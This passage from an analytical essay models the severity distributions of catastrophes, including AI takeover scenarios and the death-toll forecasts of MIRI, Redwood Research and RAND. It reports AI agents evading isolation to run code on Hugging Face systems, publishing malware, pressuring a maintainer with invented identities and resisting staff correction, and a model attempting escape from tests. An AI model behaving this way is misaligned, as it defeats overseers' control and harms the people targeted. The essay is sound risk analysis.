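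Nordhaus makes a similar criticism of the dismal theorem. Scientists' views on climate sensitivity draw on physics, models and past climates as well as statistical samples, so he sees little reason to start from a prior that ignores that evidence. From 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data, he derived an upper limit of about 11°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, and suggested cutting the distribution off at around 12°C. Weitzman responds to such limits that capping the temperature does not cap the harm, since nobody knows how much damage 12°C would do. He also acknowledged that a prior that falls fast enough would make the result finite, but the result would then depend on that prior.

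### Showing how much depends on the tail

An analyst can show these choices by dividing the mean into bands of severity. The table does this for the two curves compared earlier: a lognormal with a median of 1,000 deaths and σ = 3, and the same curve with its worst 1% replaced by a power law. Death tolls above 8 billion count as 8 billion.

| Deaths in the event | Contribution to the mean, lognormal | Contribution to the mean, power-law tail |
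|---|---|---|
| Under 1 million | 22,000 (24%) | 22,000 (5%) |
| 1 million to 100 million | 50,000 (56%) | 70,000 (17%) |
| Over 100 million | 18,000 (20%) | 330,000 (78%) |
| All events | 90,000 | 420,000 |

The two means differ almost entirely because of events that kill more than 100 million people. The two curves nearly match on the historical data, though a reader who saw only the means might look for the difference there.

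Changing the cap shows how much of the mean comes from the very largest events. Counting every toll above 800 million as 800 million lowers the lognormal's mean by 3% and the other curve's by nearly half. Raising a cap usually changes the mean less. When Cirillo and Taleb raised their cap from the 2015 world population to 9 billion, the mean toll of conflicts with more than 145,000 rescaled deaths rose only from 36.9 million to 40.4 million.

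Nordhaus suggests applying a similar test to the decision itself. A planner deciding how far buildings should be from an earthquake fault could first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year, then add those with a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%, and so on. If the recommended distance soon stops changing, rarer earthquakes don't matter for that decision. If the distance keeps growing, the planner needs to justify any probability cut-off.

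Experts can also directly estimate the probability that severity exceeds a given threshold, instead of giving a median and a range and letting a formula generate the tail. Pindyck thought they could avoid much of the argument about curves by asking whether the chance of more than 10°C of warming is below 1% or above 4%.

Experts' estimates of the chance that deaths will exceed given thresholds put limits on the mean without a fitted curve. Suppose experts say that an event has a 10% chance of killing more than 1 million people, a 1% chance of killing more than 100 million and a 0.2% chance of killing more than 1 billion. If the world population of about 8 billion is the highest possible toll, the mean is between 2.9 million deaths, with every toll at the bottom of its band, and 34 million, with every toll at the top. Nearly half of that gap comes from not knowing how far above 1 billion the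 worst tolls would be, so the experts could narrow it by also estimating the chance of more than 4 billion deaths.

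## How AI catastrophes could be distributed by severity

No AI system has caused deaths on the scale of a great war or epidemic, so researchers have no past death tolls to fit a curve to. They can still ask what would limit deaths on each route to catastrophe, and what severity distribution would result. For some routes, the distribution would probably have a tail like those of wars and epidemics. For others, much of the probability may lie in a *spike* at a single toll, such as the death of everyone.

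Most classifications sort AI risks by cause. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) distinguishes malicious use, competitive races, organisational accidents and rogue AIs, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse, misalignment and systemic effects. Sorting by severity requires slightly different groups, because events with the same cause can have very different maximum death tolls.

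### What limits deaths on each route

An accident in a deployed system directly harms only the people who depend on what that system controls, such as a city's traffic or a region's power supply, so most accidents should kill few people or nobody. A large death toll would require a cascade, in which one failure causes others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how a power failure could disrupt communications, then logistics, then food and health care, while the loss of communications delays repairs.

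The size of a cascade depends on R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If R is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures, including itself, which is two at R = 0.5 and ten at R = 0.9. In the simplest model, where failures spread independently, sizes at R = 1 follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.5, far below the 1.43 threshold for tail dominance. If R is above 1, some cascades stop only when they run out of new parts to disable, and the chance of this is about 18% at R = 1.1. A small change in how tightly systems depend on one another can therefore turn a thin tail into a power law, and then into a spike at the size of the whole network.

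Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example by engineering a disease or attacking infrastructure. These hazards already exist, and AI could make them more frequent or more severe. If attacks became twice as frequent but their severity distribution stayed the same, expected deaths would double. But AI might help the most capable attackers more than the others, which would widen the distribution. If the death toll per attack is lognormal, raising σ from 2 to 2.5 roughly triples the mean without changing the median.

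Deaths from engineered diseases would probably have a heavy-tailed distribution because deaths from natural epidemics do, but a curve fitted to natural epidemics is weak evidence about engineered pathogens. An attack on infrastructure would kill people mainly by cutting off services. If it cut off electricity worldwide for long enough to reduce harvests, deaths would follow the harm function for food shocks.

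A fault shared by many copies of one model produces a different severity distribution. Suppose that 10,000 copies each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and that each failure kills ten people. The average is 1,000 deaths a year. If the copies fail independently, the toll will almost always be between 700 and 1,300. If they all fail together, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that 100,000 people do. The shared fault puts a spike in the distribution at the number of people the copies can harm, which may be far below the population cap.

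The average is the same in both cases only because each failure kills the same number of people. In practice, 10,000 simultaneous failures might overwhelm hospitals that could treat the victims of 100. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model this problem for AI agents, systems that take actions rather than only make predictions. In their model, adding agents built on the same foundation model never reduces the average loss in the worst cases below a floor. They also derive a threshold for contagion between agents. Their parameters are illustrative and they focus mainly on finance, so the model supports the shape of the distribution but not any particular death toll.

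AI could make war more likely, or make a small war more likely to escalate. Competition can push countries to deploy AI unsafely, and autonomous weapons can remove human oversight from decisions to kill. The severity distribution would still depend on weapons, targets and harvests. Grilo estimates that 10.3% of nuclear attacks grow into large wars, which kill an average of 392 million people through famine. That implies about 40 million expected famine deaths per attack. If faster decisions doubled the share of attacks that escalate, expected famine deaths per attack would double to about 81 million.

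For misuse and war, only the deaths that would not have happened without AI are attributable to it. An analyst who adds every death from AI-assisted epidemics and wars to existing estimates for those hazards will count some deaths twice.

Loss of control happens if AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. The extreme case is a takeover, in which these systems seize effectively all power. Researchers disagree about whether a takeover would kill nearly everyone, and this disagreement matters most for the severity distribution.

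| Route | What limits the toll | Likely severity distribution, given an event |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | What the system controls and how far failures spread | Mostly small tolls, with a heavier tail if cascades spread easily |
| Misuse | The disease or infrastructure involved, and the response | A heavy tail, similar to that of the existing hazard |
| Shared faults | The number of copies and what depends on them | A spike at the reach of the model |
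| AI-accelerated war | Weapons, targets and food supplies | Similar to other wars, with more weight on escalation |
| Loss of control | The systems' goals and abilities, and the population cap | A spike near the cap, or a wide range of tolls |

### Where nuclear winter is a good comparison

The severity of many AI catastrophes, like the amount of soot from a nuclear war, could be written as a product of several factors. These might be how capable the system or attacker is, how widely the harm spreads, how long it goes unnoticed and how badly the response fails. For a single agent, Nagaraj and Lee similarly multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far its effects reach.

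Time to detection can widen this distribution more than any factor in the soot calculation. Suppose a harm doubles in size every four days until someone notices it, and an analyst is 90% sure that detection will take between 20 and 60 days. The harm doubles 5 times in 20 days and 15 times in 60, so a threefold range of times produces a thousandfold range of sizes. If the time is normally distributed, the size is lognormal with σ = 2.1, and the worst tenth of outcomes account for 80% of the mean. A factor with the same threefold range that multiplied the toll directly would have a σ of only 0.33.

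However, a single product would not fit every route. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors makes the whole risk zero if any one of them is zero. This is right for soot, because a city without fuel cannot burn. But a person can do great harm with an AI system that has almost no autonomy, and one action can have lasting effects even if the system then stops running.

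Nuclear winter and AI risk also both involve thresholds. Nuclear winter may cause little famine until soot passes some level, and AI may cause few deaths until a system can defeat the safeguards around it. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models losses as zero below a critical value of a control parameter, such as computing power, and heavy-tailed above it.

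The model is not based on data, and its derivation combines two incompatible assumptions. The first is that losses grow with a parameter's distance above a threshold. If losses are proportional to that distance raised to a fixed power, they have a power-law tail only if the parameter does. The second is that losses grow without limit as the parameter approaches the threshold from above. If losses are proportional to 1/distanceʳ, they have a tail exponent of 1/r even when the parameter has a thin tail. This assumption is hard to justify for AI because it implies that barely crossing the threshold causes the largest losses. A threshold can therefore separate harmless outcomes from harmful ones without producing a heavy tail.

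Deaths from either hazard cannot exceed the world population, so expected deaths are almost the same for near-extinction as for extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, enough for the species to recover.

### Where the comparison fails

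An attacker or an AI system could adapt to whatever defenders do, whereas soot does not react to rationing or new crops. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, better detection can lead an attacker with a fixed amount of effort to concentrate on irreversible harm. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects that a superintelligent adversary would hide its abilities until it could strike decisively, and might prepare many attempts, only one of which would need to work. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities.

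If ten independent attempts each had a 20% chance of success, there would be an 89% chance that at least one succeeded. The attempts would probably not be independent, because one failure could alert people to the others. Concealment would also widen the severity distribution by correlating the factors that determine severity, since the most capable systems would be the hardest both to detect and to stop.

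Extrapolation from past wars assumes that the frequency of small events helps predict the frequency of large ones. This assumption would fail if AI systems attempted a takeover only when they were likely to win, because a long record without small attempts would then be weak evidence against a large one.

The comparison is even weaker because copies of a model are correlated. If they all have the same fault, running more copies does not average it out, whereas local differences between cities do average out in a war that burns many of them.

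The soot calculation also has a physical limit, because a fire cannot emit more carbon than its fuel contains. MIRI sees no comparable limit that would stop AI progress at human ability. Vermeer's team did identify practical constraints on any attempt at extinction. An AI system would need to control important physical systems, to have people's help or at least their inattention, and to keep operating after society collapsed. MIRI accepts that experiments and construction take time, but expects superintelligence to find ways to shorten them. Nobody has measured how much these constraints would reduce a death toll.

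Analysts can list the stages between a nuclear detonation and a famine, but they can't list all the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. An estimate based on a list of known scenarios leaves out the last group, however carefully the analyst assigns the probabilities.

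### A tail compared with a spike

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance of a misuse event whose death toll is lognormal, with a median of 100,000 and σ = 2.5. The mean toll is 100,000 × exp(2.5²/2), or about 2.3 million, so the event contributes about 23,000 expected deaths. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that a loss of control kills all 8 billion people. This contributes 8 million expected deaths, about 350 times as many.

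The misuse event has such a heavy tail that the worst tenth of its outcomes account for 89% of its own expected deaths, but the details of that tail hardly affect the overall total.

| Change to the invented numbers | Total expected deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 8.02 million |
| Misuse event is ten times as likely | 8.23 million |
| Misuse toll has σ = 3 instead of 2.5 | 8.08 million |
| Loss of control is half as likely | 4.02 million |
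| Loss of control kills half of all people | 4.02 million |
| Loss of control has a probability of 1 in a million | 31,000 |

The spike, a loss of control that kills everyone, contributes more expected deaths than the tail if its probability is above about 3 in a million. Probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are both above that threshold, but they produce total expected deaths that differ almost a hundredfold. The estimate therefore depends on a single disputed probability.

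A tail and a spike can look identical when severities are grouped into broad categories. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gave "more than 1 million deaths" as an example of its most severe category, which would include both 2 million deaths and the death of everyone.

Whether the spike counts as tail dominance depends on the definition of the event. If the two invented events never happen together, loss of control is one outcome in 11 and accounts for 99.7% of expected deaths, so the estimate for AI catastrophes as a whole is tail-dominated. An estimate for loss of control alone is not tail-dominated, because the same number of people die every time. No estimate can be tail-dominated if the average event kills more than 20% of people, because the worst tenth of outcomes can contribute at most 10% of the population to that average, which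 is less than half of it.

### Why some expect nearly everyone to die

MIRI considers extinction the default outcome if developers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Its research leaders put the probability above 90% if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term. They argue that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and control. An AI system with the wrong goals would therefore have reason to take resources that people need, and to remove people as possible rivals or creators of rival systems. Even if people posed no threat to it, its rapidly expanding industry could make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

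If this argument is right, partial death tolls are unlikely because the process would not naturally stop while people still have enough air, water and food. The argument has several steps, each open to dispute. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) reviews a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make this argument, and he considers it unproven.

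The distribution in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* has a similar shape but puts much more probability on good outcomes. Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny captive population, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. One of his reasons for thinking the middle range unlikely is that people would fight back if industrial expansion began to kill them. They would either win early or give the AI system a reason to exterminate them.

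He also argues that societies limit damage until their defences fail, after which deaths rise suddenly. Hospitals keep an epidemic's death rate down until they have too many patients, and an army may protect civilians until it loses. This is a strong argument for a steep harm function, but it does not show that the curve continues to extinction, because survivors may be scattered beyond the reach of whatever killed the others.

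Levin compares killing about half of humanity to an air crash that kills half the passengers. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, he writes, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that only some passengers survive. The analogy works only for a cause that reaches everyone with similar force, because the world's people live in very different places, while passengers in one aircraft all experience the same impact.

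Dispersal may protect people less if an AI system has unlimited time to kill them. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer's team, argues that an AI system that had taken control would probably keep it and could kill the remaining survivors at any later time. This is a reasonable objection to arguments that rely on survivors hiding, provided that the system's control is complete and permanent.

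### Why others expect survivors

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would on average kill about half of the people now alive and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, but they break the deaths down by cause.

Industrial expansion makes the largest contribution. Greenblatt accepts that it would kill everyone if AI systems gave no weight to human survival. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take much less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually use, so a very weak preference for human survival could be enough. It might come from training, or from trade with other beings that value human survival. He estimates a chance of around 70% that such a preference exists and is enough, before allowing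 for stronger ones. For industrial expansion alone, he estimates a 15% chance of extinction and an average death rate of about 30%.

The takeover itself could also kill many people, because violence might help AI systems win or keep power. Failed attempts could be deadly too. Greenblatt expects such violence to kill about 25% of people on average if industrial expansion does not cause extinction. AI goals that favour killing people add a smaller risk. On these estimates, the 25% of takeovers that end in extinction account for about half of the expected deaths. The other half comes from the remaining 75% of takeovers, in which about 35% of people die on average.

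The weakest assumption is that AI systems would care at least a little about human survival. Greenblatt put the chance of this at 85%, but a reader who replied to him put it at no more than 10% to 15%. If the reader is right, the most likely result is that industrial expansion would kill nearly everyone. Neither estimate is based on data. A reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, a forum post that argues for the deadlier view, gives takeover "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of killing billions.

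| Forecast | Condition | Chance that all or nearly all die | Average share killed | Most that the worst tenth could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | No aggressive policy response soon | Over 90% | Over 90% | 11% |
| Levin | None on takeover | 29% | About 33% | About 30% |
| Levin | Takeover | About 78% | 89% | 11% |
| Redwood Research | Takeover | 25% | 50% | 20% |

None of these forecasts is tail-dominated, because the expected death toll in each is well above 20% of humanity. As in Rodriguez's model of nuclear war, most of the inequality comes from whether the event happens at all.

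Levin's 89% and Greenblatt's 50% are also less comparable than they look, because Greenblatt's definition includes takeovers with few deaths. Levin's figure matches a calculation that counts an outcome as a takeover if and only if it kills more than 1% of people. If another 10 percentage points of his forecast were takeovers with few deaths, his average would fall to about 70%.

This disagreement has a limited effect on expected deaths, because replacing Greenblatt's 50% with MIRI's near-total outcome would at most double the toll of a takeover. The probability of a takeover is uncertain by far more than a factor of two. Greenblatt and Levin both say that their disagreement about the toll should hardly affect what people do.

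Vermeer doubts that AI would cause human extinction. His team initially hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. After examining nuclear war, disease and climate change, they concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to cause but not impossible. They expected some people to survive even if every nuclear weapon were used. They considered disease a more plausible threat, although isolated communities would be hard to reach.

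The RAND team thought that none of its scenarios could happen by accident, and that an AI system would need to have extinction as an objective. In MIRI's main argument, an AI system wouldn't need that objective, because people could die as a side effect of industry built for another purpose. The RAND team began with three known threats, so its results are weaker evidence about a world that AI systems had already rebuilt for their own use.

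Vermeer's conclusion also has little effect on expected deaths. His team considered only human extinction and excluded lesser outcomes such as societal collapse, so a catastrophe that killed 7 billion people would not count against its hypothesis. A reader can accept that extinction is nearly impossible and still believe in a spike that contributes almost as many expected deaths. Rejecting the spike would require reasons to think that AI systems are very unlikely to gain that much power, or would kill few people if they did.

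Some critics argue that if AI abilities grow gradually, there may be a long period in which AI systems gain more from compromise with people and one another than from conflict. Failures in that period could be partial, and people could learn from them. This would shift probability from the spike in the severity distribution to smaller death tolls, unless cooperation only delayed a takeover until it was easier.

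### Gradual harm and harm without deaths

A catastrophe may also develop gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts sudden, decisive catastrophes with an accumulation of smaller harms that eventually passes a critical threshold. Grey and Segerie's examples of these gradual processes include the erosion of shared knowledge, the concentration of power, mass unemployment and growing dependence on AI.

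Accumulated harm is hard to place in a severity distribution because its severity depends on whether the steps are counted separately or as one event. Each step might cause few deaths, but the total could be very large if the weakened society later failed to feed itself or contain an epidemic. Many gradual harms would also be recoverable. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. Their examples include unemployment and surveillance, which could affect billions of people without killing them.

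The most severe outcomes may not involve deaths at all. Sienicki and Sienicki separate human extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it. People could be alive and prosperous in such a world. To include it, they split the probability of a permanent catastrophe into two parts:

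P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss given catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without catastrophe)

Here "catastrophe" means a civilisation-scale disaster that an analyst has specified in advance. A calculation of expected deaths would give almost no weight to a takeover in which nobody died, and would rank it below an accident that killed 1,000 people but left everyone else in control of their future.

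Definitions of death can blur this boundary. Greenblatt counts a person as dead if an AI system changes them, without informed consent, into someone extremely different, so his 50% covers more than literal deaths. He also counts extinction that happens up to 300 years after a takeover. If AI systems waited a century before killing everyone, a count limited to people alive today would miss nearly all of those deaths.

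## What evidence exists on the severity of AI harm

Evidence about the severity of AI harm has to come from incident records, insurers' models, expert judgement and experiments, because there is no record of mass deaths from AI. Much of this evidence measures outcomes such as money lost or how often systems misbehave, rather than deaths.

### AI agents in other people's systems

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that the agents turned an internal software registry into a message board, got around the restrictions meant to isolate them, and ran code on 41 of the workers in Hugging Face's live data service. OpenAI calls this the most severe case it has found. By early October, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100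 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026), OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for more.

Other developers have reported smaller cases. An agent running on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists a false murder tip that another Anthropic model submitted to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam and went no further.

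The number of incidents depends heavily on what counts as one. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counts the Hugging Face incident among 80 that showed a loss of control. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who say that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Some come from tests in which the companies try to make their models misbehave, and investigators know of no real-world harm from most of the incidents.

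| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 1 |
| Incidents alleged in California's lawsuit | 80 |
| Organisations notified by OpenAI | More than 100 |
| Agents that joined the Hugging Face attack | About 700 |
| Incidents under investigation | Tens of thousands |

A large count of incidents can reflect heavy testing more than danger. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its closed test environment in 1.5% of runs of an experiment where it could not finish the task any other way. At that rate, 200,000 similar runs would produce 3,000 attempts.

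The records are more useful for assessing one component of severity, how long an agent can act before someone stops it. The malicious package was available for about an hour, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 8 to 13 July. OpenAI has conceded that warning signs in the preceding weeks could have led to an earlier response. Hacking attempts on Canada's national archives, which may or may not have come from OpenAI's agents, took place on 28 May and 9 June. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* reports that Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, told the Canadian government about them on 28 September.

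These times range from an hour to nearly four months, a much wider spread than the threefold range in the earlier example, where a harm doubles until someone notices it. But nothing here was doubling, and the attempts that went unnoticed longest had apparently failed. Serious damage would probably have been noticed sooner.

Anthropic's review of another Mythos 5 incident is more worrying on this point. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malware. Anthropic found that the model was very hard to dissuade, even after staff told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. If an agent can't be talked out of an attack, how long the attack lasts depends on how quickly people can cut off its access.

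### What a record without mass deaths can rule out

If none of n independent incidents caused mass deaths, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of mass deaths per incident is about 3/n. That limit is 3.7% for 80 incidents and 1 in 10,000 for 30,000 incidents. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a billion deaths would still add 100,000 expected deaths per incident, so even 30,000 incidents without mass deaths would not rule out a very high mean.

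The true limit is also looser than this because the incidents are not independent. Many involve the same models in similar test environments, so thousands of them may provide little more information than a few dozen would. Most also happened while a model was trying to pass a test, so they are weak evidence about what a model would do if someone directed it to kill people.

Data on individual deaths also reveal little about the tail. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) mentions a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits over AI systems. But if every case involves one death and the minimum toll is also set at one, the formula used to fit war deaths divides by zero. Taken literally, the tail would be infinitely thin, which would absurdly imply that no AI incident will ever kill more than one person.

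### Fewer incidents per use and larger losses

Trout and colleagues wrote their report for insurers, who want to know whether they can cover losses caused by AI agents. The report includes an index of AI use and an index of AI incidents, the latter built from public databases, company disclosures and lawsuits. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and use by roughly 350%. Over the two years, incidents roughly quadrupled while use grew about twentyfold, so incidents per use fell by about 80%.

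The total matters more than the rate per use for expected deaths per year. If the average severity of an incident had stayed the same, total harm would have quadrupled over those two years, even though each use became safer. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions, and that the indices combine very different kinds of incident.

They also argue that the largest losses are growing. In their 2022 example, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline then had to honour. In their 2025 example, a lawsuit against Google alleges that false statements in its AI search results cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They expect some of the wrongful-death cases to settle for millions or tens of millions.

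Part of this growth would happen even if the severity distribution never changed, because the largest of n losses grows roughly as n^(1/α). With α = 1, four times as many incidents would produce a largest loss about four times as big. The increase from a refund to tens of millions is much greater, but these are examples chosen from the public record, and the refund was probably not the worst AI loss of 2022.

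Trout and colleagues tend to use "thickening tails" to mean both larger losses and a heavier tail, but the tail becomes heavier only if the largest losses grow faster than ordinary ones. Nobody has published data on AI losses that could show this.

Trout and colleagues' better argument is that a single defect could cause losses for thousands of customers at once, because three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments. This is the shared-fault route described earlier. They conclude that losses could become heavy-tailed if little is done to control the largest risks, but this is a forecast rather than a measurement.

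Cyber incidents are the nearest thing to a loss history for this mechanism, and two of them show how far a fault in a widely shared component can reach. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. SC Media describes self-spreading malware in 2026 whose first wave compromised more than 170 software packages. Those packages had been downloaded over 518 million times in total, though this is not a count of infected machines.

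A tail measured in dollars would still be a poor guide to deaths. Trout and colleagues put American losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001 at roughly $150 billion, perhaps a few times the losses from the CrowdStrike failure. But the attacks killed thousands of people, while the CrowdStrike failure mostly disrupted business. Legal settlements also distort dollar figures because they depend on the defendant's wealth and the victim's age.

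Trout and colleagues propose a way to price AI insurance without a long claims history. The insurer estimates a customer's expected loss from performance tests, records of use, the system's safeguards and the industry it works in, then adds a charge for *accumulation risk*, the chance that many customers suffer losses together. This charge accounts for nearly all of the tail's effect on the price, but insurers have the least data for estimating it.

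### Scenario writing combined with underwriting

Carpenter and colleagues begin with a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process. Catastrophes happen at random at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes a loss Z drawn from the same distribution. The total loss over t years is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes in that time. The average total is λ × t × the mean of Z, the same frequency-times-severity rule that applies to floods and storms.

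Analysts can't use the formula to find out whether the tail dominates, because they have to supply the distribution of Z themselves. In their simplest version, Carpenter and colleagues assume that Z is exponential, which rules out tail dominance. They also present a more general model, but using any such model requires information about what could go wrong and how bad it would be.

Carpenter and colleagues propose getting evidence on severity from two groups that work independently. One group writes detailed stories of catastrophes that have never happened. Insurance underwriters then estimate the probability of each catastrophe and the losses it would cause, and decision-makers combine the results. The groups repeat the process to gradually add events nobody had thought of. The separation is presumably meant to keep the people who invent a vivid disaster from also deciding how likely it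 is.

A federal terrorism insurance programme in the United States asks insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta, at a stated time and with a stated wind. The estimates cover property damage, lost business and workers' compensation.

The invented AI scenarios below show what the method adds to a record of past events.

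| Scenario | Events per year | Mean deaths per event | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in hospital software | 1 in 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Long regional power failure | 1 in 200 | 20,000 | 100 |
| Engineered epidemic | 1 in 10,000 | 50 million | 5,000 |

A ten-year record would have a 95% chance of containing neither of the last two events. An analyst who relied on it would probably estimate about five deaths a year, a thousandth of the true figure. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for this habit of inferring future risks only from past ones.

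But 98% of the total comes from the epidemic, and the underwriters would have to estimate its rate without any claims to check it against. An attack at one exact corner and time is also almost impossible, so they need to combine the losses from that specific scenario with the probability of the whole class of similar attacks. If two scenarios belong to overlapping classes, adding them together counts some deaths twice.

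Carpenter and colleagues expect the method to restrain pessimism as well as complacency, because spelling out each step may show how many unlikely things must happen. That seems right for catastrophes with a definite sequence of steps, but the method would help less with an adversary who could find a route the writers had missed.

### A top category with no upper limit

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. For each of 24 AI risks, experts who claimed relevant knowledge divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

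With no additional effort to reduce the risks, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the top severity level. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. The average expert estimated that pragmatic precautions would lower both to about 12%.

The top level starts at a million deaths and has no upper limit, so these answers don't determine an average death toll. The next table combines the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks with different tails above one million deaths. The 21% is assumed for now to refer only to deaths. Tolls above 8 billion count as 8 billion.

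| Assumption about tolls above 1 million | Mean toll at the top level | Contribution to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 1.4 | 3.4 million | 0.7 million |
| Power law, α = 1 | 10 million | 2.1 million |
| Power law, α = 0.5 | 178 million | 37 million |
| Everyone dies | 8 billion | 1.7 billion |

All four rows are consistent with every answer the experts gave. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 2,000, and the survey has no information that could narrow the range.

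The lower end could be even smaller, because an outcome could also reach the top level through financial losses above $100 billion or very large harms to democracy, rights or privacy. Experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from false information at 12.8%, and most of them were probably not picturing a million deaths. The organisers admit that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

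The probabilities may also be unreliable. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and those who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their colleagues. The organisers note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The experts disagreed most about the top severity level, the one that matters for the tail.

### Forecasts at stated death tolls

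Forecasts at two different death tolls are more informative, because they imply an exponent. If P₁ is the chance of exceeding a toll s₁ and P₂ is the chance of exceeding a larger toll s₂, then

α = ln(P₁/P₂) / ln(s₂/s₁)

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs tournaments on long-range questions, set its threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* compares its own results with tournament forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% for such an AI catastrophe by 2030. Such catastrophes would therefore account for at least 80,000 expected deaths at the lowest forecast and at least 2.8 million at the highest.

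Combining them with the 21% from the Delphi survey gives a rough exponent for the range between 1 million and 800 million deaths.

| Chance of more than 1 million deaths | Exponent if 800 million has a 0.35% chance | Exponent if 800 million has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0.61 | 1.14 |
| 2.1% | 0.27 | 0.80 |

The second row covers the case where only a tenth of the experts' 21% involved more than a million deaths. All four exponents are below 1.43, the threshold for tail dominance. Starting from 21%, the exponent would reach that threshold only if forecasters put the chance of 800 million deaths below about 0.0015%.

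This calculation combines answers that different people gave to different questions in different years, so it doesn't describe any one group's beliefs. The true exponent is lower than the table shows if the subject experts overestimate the chance of a million deaths, and higher if the forecasters overestimate the chance of 800 million.

The institute's figure for extinction does not require such a mixture. Participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%. They would have to believe that AI had at least an 81% chance of killing more than 800 million people for the exponent between 800 million and 8 billion deaths to reach 1.43. Any lower probability implies a heavier tail. If the chance were 6%, for example, the exponent would be 0.3, and half of the catastrophes that large would kill everyone. That distribution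 is closer to the spike described in the previous section than to the tail for wars.

At a 3% probability, extinction alone contributes 240 million expected deaths over the century. Nobody can check this forecast against outcomes. A forecaster's good record on elections or economic data is some evidence of careful judgement, but it isn't enough to tell whether the probability should be 3% or 0.3%.

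### A trial that measures frequency

Experiments can directly measure some causes of AI harm, but usually those that affect how often the harm happens. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work relevant to making a virus. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. They worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

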